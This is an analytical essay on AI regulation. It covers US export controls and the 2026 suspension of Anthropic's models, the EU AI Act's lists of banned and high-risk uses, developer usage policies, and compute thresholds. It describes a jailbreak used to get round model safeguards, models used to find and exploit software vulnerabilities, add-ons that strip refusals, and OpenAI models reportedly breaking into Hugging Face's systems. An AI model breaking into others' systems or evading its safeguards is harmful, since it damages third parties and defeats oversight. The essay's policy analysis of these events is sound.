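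This burden is reasonable for a company with 40 customers and a sales engineer who visits them, but much heavier for an AI company. Suppose a chatbot has 300 million users, of whom 300 work for a hostile intelligence service. A screening system that catches 90% of the spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 270 spies and about 3 million innocent people.

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 divides its catch-all powers among four articles.

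| Article | Unlisted items covered | What triggers control |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Items that may be for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for military goods exported illegally | National authorities inform the exporter, or the exporter learns of the use and must report it |
| 5 | Surveillance technology that may be for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law | The same |
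| 9 | Items that one member state considers a threat to public security or human rights | That state bans the export or requires a licence |
| 10 | Items on another member state's national list | National authorities inform the exporter of a worrying use |

Under Articles 4 and 5, an exporter that learns of a prohibited use must tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence, so part of the judgment returns to officials. But governments may extend both articles to exporters who merely have grounds for suspicion, so a German and a Spanish company could have different duties for the same sale. Article 5 also refers to what an exporter learns from its "due diligence findings", which leaves some doubt about whether the duty applies to a company that made no enquiries.

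Articles 9 and 10 let member states turn a general power over exports into lists. In 2023, the Netherlands used Article 9 to require licences for some advanced chipmaking machines that the EU as a whole did not yet control. Other member states can then use the Dutch list under Article 10, but they must first warn the exporter.

### Letters to one company

American officials can also tell a company directly that a particular export requires a licence. An "is informed" letter imposes the requirement immediately, so the company doesn't have to guess what its customer intends. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that they often precede public rules. For example, officials sent Nvidia a letter about the A100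 in August 2022 and published the chip rule about six weeks later.

BIS doesn't publish its letters, so outsiders can't tell how many it sends or how often it withdraws them. Some become public because a company has to warn its shareholders. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed a letter that stopped its sales of the H20 and said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The following month, BIS sent letters to several makers of chip-design software, then withdrew them about five weeks later. A letter is clear to the company that receives it, but a competitor with a similar product may not know it exists.

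### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used this power against two AI models, Claude Fable 5, which was available to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which was not. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order suspended access for foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably determine its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

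Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. He also published no test that a model had to pass.

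*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the conflicting accounts that the government and Anthropic gave of what happened. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had found only a few minor, already known flaws.

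Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

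Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments Anthropic had made: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter includes no criteria for restoring them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

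### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal objection is that a chatbot's user receives only text, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown notes that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

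If an engineer in Texas gives controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk, American law treats this as an export to Brazil. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this "deemed export" rule covers the release of technology or source code, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Object code is excluded even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The essay uses this as an analogy to answer a likely government argument that a foreign company could ask a model vast numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers.

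Rozenshtein offers a narrower theory that would help the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. This theory fits the danger much better, because a spy with working attack code doesn't need the weights. But Lutnick's order named whole models rather than particular answers. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

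The order also went well beyond the provision it cited, Section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in certain countries. The ban covered civilians such as a nurse in Toronto or a programmer in Osaka. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

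Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for suspending access first and examining the technical evidence afterwards. Export law has always covered intangible technology, and officials can stop access immediately if they believe a jailbreak has given foreigners dangerous abilities. An intelligence service could do a lot of damage while lawyers spent three months on a public rule. This argument supports a short emergency suspension, but it is weaker support for keeping the grounds secret after the suspension ends.

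### Which capability was too dangerous

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests that the government might have applied. One is based on whether a model has a sensitive ability, and the other on what the model adds to the tools an adversary already has. Almost every frontier model would meet the first test. The second is narrower but harder to apply, because officials would have to know what every competing model can do. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the first test because it is easier to administer.

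The public evidence doesn't fit either test well. Spencer Fane reports that Amazon's researchers used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce the results. If so, Fable 5 added little, and a test of ability alone should have covered the other two models. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Officials may have had additional evidence. Hoefer mentions a single-sourced report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this with it.

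Perhaps the government was judging the safeguards. The models that returned in July were presumably as capable as those that went offline in June, but they had a better filter and came with new promises from their developer. Regulating what the public can get a model to do makes sense, but a developer then needs to know how reliable its safeguards must be. Anthropic argues that no company can prevent every jailbreak, and that banning any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

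Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a congressional committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks". Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, so a company's request to sell one item can get more scrutiny than an order that withdraws a product worldwide.

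### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for voluntary testing before release. Developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days early and help it choose "trusted partners" to use the model first. The President disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security published an argument that courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in statute.

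The June 12 order made it much riskier to decline. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials reportedly cleared a broad launch in July, and argues that these steps together amount to licensing. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to these two companies, although an ordinary licensing law would also specify what applicants must submit and how they can appeal.

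The administration finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining state of the art. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd if the purpose is to limit dangerous capabilities, because a developer can't withdraw published weights or repair their safeguards after someone removes them. A company near the boundary might also avoid the framework by publishing its model's weights, though this would be expensive if the model cost a lot to train.

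Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers complained about the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. In October, the unanswered questions listed in Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still included which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether developers could share models with foreign governments. The White House then refused to release key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

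Some secrecy is justified for tests of hacking ability, as it is for tests of dangerous biology. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a computing or capability threshold, so developers know whether the government will review them. The chemical weapons treaty similarly has public schedules for routine checks, backed by a broader ban.

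### Who has to resolve the uncertainty

A catch-all clause extends the law to cases that a list omits, but someone still has to decide which cases it covers. For chemical weapons, the hard cases are fairly rare. A government that sprays a nerve agent on a door handle can deny having done it, but can't plausibly claim that the agent was for farming. With AI, the same request to find and fix software flaws can come from an attacker or from the engineer who maintains the software, so officials have difficulty judging its purpose even when they have the whole conversation.

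An exporter has to judge its customers when its duty depends on what it knows. Officials make that judgment when the duty depends on a letter, but the recipient may still have to guess how far the order extends. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought Lutnick's letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". With less than 90 minutes and the threat of prosecution, Anthropic had little chance to test that reading. It chose the broadest interpretation, and American customers whom the order didn't cover lost access for 18 days.

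A letter does the least damage when a public rule soon replaces it, as happened with the A100. For AI, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of its control list. Developers could then check their models before release, and officials could still use letters for dangers that the category missed. In July, a Republican on the committee asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than fund more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not equate to "more national security".

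## Lists of prohibited and high-risk AI uses in practice

A company that sells AI in the European Union can look up most of its obligations in advance, because the AI Act contains two lists of uses. Article 5 bans practices such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which stay legal but will require risk management, documentation, human oversight and other precautions.

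### How the lists work and change

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under employment, for example, it includes software that a provider intends for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates, but not software for booking interview rooms.

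Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, the system must do no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, look for departures from earlier decisions, or prepare for someone else's assessment. A program that puts CVs into a common format probably qualifies, but one that ranks the applicants does not. The provider makes this judgment without a regulator's approval, but must document it before sale and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, simplified the database entry but kept the duty to register.

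A vendor has an incentive to call a ranking tool "preparatory" so that it qualifies for the exemption. The Act limits this by treating every listed system that profiles people as high-risk, and software can hardly rank job applicants without profiling them. The exemption is easier to abuse when a system assesses something other than a person, such as the pressure in a water main.

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation if the use belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend this to six. If landlords started using AI to score prospective tenants, the Commission could probably add this use itself, because housing is arguably an essential service. But none of the eight areas would cover AI agents that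 negotiate phone contracts for elderly customers and often accept bad terms, so Parliament and the Council would have to legislate to add that use. They would also have to legislate to change the prohibited uses in Article 5, although the Commission must review both lists every year. Making a ban harder to add than a duty is reasonable, but it means the most serious harms go through the slowest procedure.

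### Emotion recognition at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the ban applies to suppliers as well as to employers and schools. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and two days later the European Commission issued draft guidelines on how to interpret it. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

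Most importantly, the guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, voice, posture or typing rhythm. The prohibition itself contains no such limit, which the Commission took from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system and from one of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. On this reading, an employer may look for signs of unhappiness in the text a worker types, but not in her typing rhythm. The table applies the guidelines to five cases.

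| System | Result under Article 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre checks its employees' voices for anger | Banned | It infers workers' emotions from biometric data |
| The same software checks the callers' voices | Not banned, but high-risk | The callers are customers |
| An employer scans the text of staff emails for low morale | Not banned | Text is not biometric data |
| A camera detects that a lorry driver is falling asleep | Not banned | Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion |
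| A wristband monitors office staff for burnout | Banned | General wellbeing is not a medical reason |

Most employers could apply this table without a lawyer. But a company that wants to find its resentful employees can switch from analysing voices to analysing emails and do much the same harm. Data protection and labour law would still give its staff some protection. The Court of Justice could also reject the Commission's reading and rule that the ban covers text. Companies that had relied on the guidelines would then have been breaking the law all along.

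Users can put general-purpose AI to prohibited uses that its provider neither designed nor sold it for. If a manager uploads a recording of a team meeting to an ordinary AI assistant and asks who sounded bitter, for example, the employer has broken the ban. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in proportionate safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses and to forbid those uses in their contracts. These measures work only as well as the provider can recognise such requests.

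### A draft built on intended purpose

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when most commercial AI systems performed a single task. Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model had no intended purpose that matched the list. In November 2021, Slovenia, then chairing the Council's negotiations, suggested that the Act should not apply to a company merely for supplying a general-purpose system. The duties would instead fall on any company that gave the system a listed purpose. If 500 software firms had built recruitment tools on one model, each would have had to vouch for training data that only the model's developer could inspect.

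OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the Council agreed its position on the Act six days later. That position would have applied some high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might use in a high-risk way, unless the provider's instructions excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. In June 2023, Parliament instead proposed requirements for the models themselves. The final Act kept the lists of uses for AI systems and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

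Part of the Council's opt-out survives in Article 25. A firm that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of one. The original provider must supply documentation, explain known weaknesses and give the firm technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service can therefore leave the firm with much less of the information it needs to fulfil its duties, although the separate rules for general-purpose models still require some documentation.

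### How long one new ban took

The newest entries in Article 5 show how quickly legislators can extend a list when they want to. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gained a picture-editing feature, and users of the social network X asked it to undress women and girls in photographs. Euronews (2026) reports that Grok generated millions of sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were calling for a ban under the AI Act by mid-January.

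The Council included a ban on nudification apps in its negotiating position on March 13 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council adopted general approach on proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), and Parliament did the same on March 26. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, and Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban applied from December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

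| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the scandal to the Council's position | Late December 2025 to March 13, 2026 | About 11 weeks |
| Negotiation | March 13 to May 7 | 8 weeks |
| Approval, signature and publication | May 7 to July 24 | 11 weeks |
| Waiting period before the ban applied | July 24 to December 2 | 19 weeks |

The whole process took about 49 weeks, which is fast for a list compared with six years for the anthrax-like *Bacillus cereus* and 27 months for Novichok agents. The longest stage came after the political argument was over.

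Conditions for adding the ban were also close to ideal. The Commission had proposed amendments to the Act on November 19, 2025, weeks before the scandal and for unrelated reasons, so legislators could add the ban to a bill already under consideration. They also had a deadline for passing that bill, because they wanted to postpone other rules before August 2. The original Act had taken more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

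The harm was already known in 2019, two years before the Commission drafted the Act, when an app called DeepNude was turning photographs of women into fake nudes. Legislators dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which do little for a woman whose colleagues have already seen the picture. The delay was more than seven years if counted from DeepNude, and most of it arose because legislators didn't act on a known problem, rather than because procedure was slow.

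Other laws applied in the meantime. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, note that authorities almost immediately opened investigations into X under data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Many member states already punished people who shared such images. The main gap was standalone apps, because the Digital Services Act does not cover a program that someone runs at home.

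### How broad the new ban is

The first new entry covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, with exemptions for certain authorised work, such as police investigations and compliance testing.

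The first ban does not cover every kind of image involved in the scandal that prompted it. Seck and Maier warned in March that many of Grok's images, such as those of women in bikinis, would not necessarily fall under the drafts. The final text has the same limit, because its recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. A fake picture of a schoolgirl in underwear, circulated by her classmates, may humiliate her as much as a nude one, but the tool that made it is probably legal under this entry. A sexual story about a named colleague also seems to fall outside the ban, which covers only images, video and audio recordings.

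The ban is less likely to catch harmless work. The recitals exclude cartoons, images of unidentifiable people, medical images made with consent, and edits that only change the background or brightness of an existing picture. These exclusions make the text long, but the developer of an app for trying on clothes can establish fairly easily that the app is legal.

The conditions for providers matter more for general-purpose AI. A ban based only on intended purpose would have covered an app advertised for undressing people and missed Grok. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes a range of tools, from those that openly advertise sexualised images of real people to general face-swapping software. Legislators therefore prohibited providers from supplying a system in either of two situations:

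- making such material is the system's intended purpose; or
- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second condition is a capability criterion inside a list of uses. The list names the harm, but whether the ban covers a general-purpose system depends on what the system can do and how well the provider has restrained it. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that providers may still develop the capability itself, and suggest safeguards such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

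How effective these safeguards must be is unclear. The operative text requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but under the recitals, measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood would be enough. If users asked an image generator to undress real people 200,000 times a month and its filters stopped 99.5% of the attempts, 1,000 images a month would still get through. Seck and Maier criticised the drafts for this ambiguity and noted that no technical safeguard can prevent every such image. They wanted providers to explain how their safeguards work in enough detail for outsiders to test them.

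The meaning of "significant technical modification" is also uncertain. If a developer publishes an image model that refuses these requests, a volunteer may release a small add-on that removes the refusals. Installing it completely changes how the model handles these requests, but takes two minutes and no skill. A developer that publishes only a model's weights may also argue that it has supplied a model, not an AI system, although the recitals mention open-source releases. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers must comply for at least five weeks before they see the final version.

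The rule is simpler for people who use AI, who break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A furniture company that makes its catalogue with a badly protected image generator has not broken the ban, even though the generator's provider has.

### Enforcement and the high-risk delay

Providers and users who break an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher figure for large companies, but *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that it is the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, which it might treat as a business expense. Authorities can also order it to withdraw the product, which is probably the greater threat to a company with only one product.

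National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over AI built into very large online platforms, and over many systems built on general-purpose models if the same corporate group develops both the model and the system. A future case about Grok would probably go to the Commission, and one about a small undressing app to a national authority.

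Authorities have been able to impose fines under Article 5 since August 2025, but none appears to have been published so far. Regulators used other laws to respond to the Grok scandal. The first eight bans may still have had an effect, because some companies may have dropped emotion recognition or social scoring products before the bans began, though nobody appears to have counted them. There is no record yet of how an authority would prove a violation or how a court would interpret the exceptions.

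There is even less experience with Annex III. Its high-risk duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties will start in August 2028. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A recruitment company could read in 2024 that its software was high-risk, but it had no agreed standard for how accurate or well documented the software had to be.

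Even the meaning of the entries was still under discussion. According to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, the Commission extended its consultation on high-risk classification to July 23, 2026, ten days before the high-risk duties were originally due to start. The amendments also confirm that if a type of system is first marketed before the new deadline, its provider may keep selling it without meeting the duties unless its design changes significantly. A vendor with a CV-ranking tool nearly ready in late 2027 would therefore have good reason to release it in November, before the deadline.

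### Developers' own lists

AI companies also publish lists of prohibited uses in their *acceptable use policies*, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with a model. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) read 30 developers' policies line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and found 127 distinct prohibitions, coincidentally the same number that Schwab and colleagues found in government rules.

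| Prohibited category | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |

Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 prohibitions, OpenAI's contained 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi contained only six. These counts exaggerate the practical differences, because Klyman counted a prohibition only where a policy used nearly identical wording. All 30 policies also had a catch-all clause against illegal content, so the 23 developers that did not mention weapons still prohibited customers from building biological weapons. The differences matter more for legal activities. For example, a campaign consultant could use a model from Google, Meta or Amazon to write speeches,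 but not one from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Klyman found little public information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that had answered an earlier survey, 10 disclosed something about how they enforced their policies, eight said whether users could appeal, and Google said it had never taken action under its generative AI policy. Developers that publish their models' weights can seldom see how people use the models. Their licences may also be hard to enforce, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model. Lawyers at a large company will probably make sure it complies with the licence anyway, but a fraudster working on a home computer has little reason to comply.

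Some entries were too broad. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery if they risked injury, but it did not define heavy machinery. A laboratory that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might therefore have violated the policy. Klyman also mentions services that help drug users stay safe, which may need to discuss topics that a ban on drug-related content forbids.

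Companies can revise their lists much faster than legislatures can. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a prohibition on "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 added detailed prohibitions on cyberattacks, but it also replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters, which allowed campaign consultants to use Claude to write speeches. In October 2025, OpenAI merged its rules into one policy for all its products. It prohibited weapons development, as well as tailored legal or medical advice given without a licensed professional's involvement. The two companies' lists still differed, and neither company had to consult outsiders before changing its own.

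### From rules to explained principles

Acceptable use policies govern customers, but developers also write documents that describe how the model itself should behave. Two of the largest developers have recently relied less on separate rules in these documents. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why its models should act in certain ways. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised its guidance around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, and retired much of its detailed advice on style. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Both companies kept some firm limits, which Anthropic reserves for especially high-stakes cases.

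This is roughly the change from rules to standards that Kaplow analysed, but the trade-offs are different. A model can apply a standard to millions of requests at little extra cost, and a user who is refused usually loses only a few seconds. But users can't predict the answer as well, and outsiders can't easily check whether the model has judged correctly. Legislators should be cautious about copying this approach, because a judge who misapplies a vague statute may send someone to prison, whereas a company that changes its mind can retrain its model.

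### The case for listing uses

The best argument for use lists is that many harms have little to do with how capable a model is. A small, crude program can reject job applicants because of their postcodes. Emotion recognition may be most harmful when it works badly, for example when it misclassifies an autistic employee as hostile. A capability criterion would exempt these systems and focus on powerful models that may never be used in hiring. To address discrimination, surveillance and humiliation, the law has to name the use or the harm.

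A list also makes a political choice visible. Testing a model can't settle whether an employer may monitor its workers' moods, because that depends on how people should treat each other at work. Elected legislators debated that question and voted on it, whereas Klyman points out that developers write their own policies without input from users, largely to reduce their legal and reputational risks. The parliamentary process has its own bias, since legislators gave years of attention to some harms and almost none to nudification until a scandal involved a famous company.

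Lists also place little burden on harmless work. A translator, a chemist and a novelist can use the same general-purpose model without reading Annex III, because none of their work is listed there. A recruiter has to read one entry, and a teacher who marks essays with AI has to read another and may need help with Article 6(3). The burden grows when an entry requires safeguards from every provider of a general-purpose system, as the new image bans do, because a filter strict enough to stop nearly all prohibited pictures will sometimes refuse a medical illustrator or a painter of nudes.

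## Capability criteria for AI models in law

The strictest duties in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models depend on what a model can do. California and New York have also passed laws aimed at the most capable models, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Most of these laws and bills use training compute as the first test.

### The EU test, step by step

A company first has to decide whether its model is general-purpose. The AI Act requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, and neither has a unit of measurement. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested a rough test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The number is only indicative, and a model that does nothing but transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even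 if its training exceeded it.

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

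The definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with each other, not with a fixed level of danger. Suppose a model released in 2026 can guide a novice through growing a virus. It will still be able to in 2029, but newer models may be far ahead of it by then, and on a literal reading it would no longer have high-impact capabilities. A relative test keeps the number of regulated models small. It suits risks that appear first in the most advanced models, but not abilities that stay dangerous after they become common.

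Nobody has to apply that definition directly in most cases, because Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. For a language model, a common estimate is:

> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers also count computing used for later training and for generating artificial training data, and their estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends.

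The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company that spent 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations training a model to describe warehouse video might succeed if the model performs poorly in chemistry and programming. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument.

The Commission must justify designating a model that falls below the threshold. Article 52 lets it designate one on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × 200 billion × 8 trillion = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 4% below the threshold.

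| Annex XIII criterion | The Lyon model (invented) | Case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 200 billion | Moderate |
| Quality or size of the training data | 8 trillion tokens, carefully filtered | Moderate |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations | Strong |
| Types of input and output | Text, code and protein sequences | Strong |
| Benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and tools | Almost level with the best model at programming, and works alone for hours | Very strong |
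| Reach in the EU market | 14,000 registered business users | Strong, since the Act presumes high impact from 10,000 |
| Number of registered end users | 900,000 | Moderate |

The Commission could very probably designate this model. The company could challenge the designation in court, or ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

A mediocre model with the same 14,000 business customers is harder to classify. Annex XIII doesn't weight its criteria, and Article 51 allows designation for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of high-impact models, so reach alone might be enough. Designating a model for its reach would make little sense if the concern is biological weapons. It is more reasonable if the concern is a fault that spreads to 14,000 businesses at once, but then the test no longer depends mainly on capability.

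### Named risks, and the duty to look for others

For models in the class, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice names the four risks described earlier (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) as dangers to test for, and requires developers who sign it to look for others. It suggests they consider major accidents, risks to public mental health and the concentration of power, among other things.

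For each risk, the developer defines tiers, usually by what the model can do, and decides which tier is acceptable. One company might set its limit at a model that helps a biology graduate culture a pathogen, and another at a model that helps someone with no training do so. The Commission's AI Office can question either choice, but the developer writes the first draft of the capability criterion for its own product.

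This is probably unavoidable while developers know more about their models than officials do. It also makes the four named risks the easiest for outsiders to check. Anyone reading a company's plan can see that it has no section on cyber offence, but an official has to think of the risk that lonely users are becoming dependent on its chatbot before noticing that the company never considered it.

Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both remain subject to the Act, but a company that doesn't follow the Code has to show compliance in another way.

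### Enforcement and models kept in-house

The Commission's powers over these providers took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can fine a provider just for refusing to answer a request for information. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine or restriction under these powers. It may be asking for documents in private, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

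People already disagree about whether the law covers models that a company uses but never sells. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, and argues that companies can't assume such models are out of scope.

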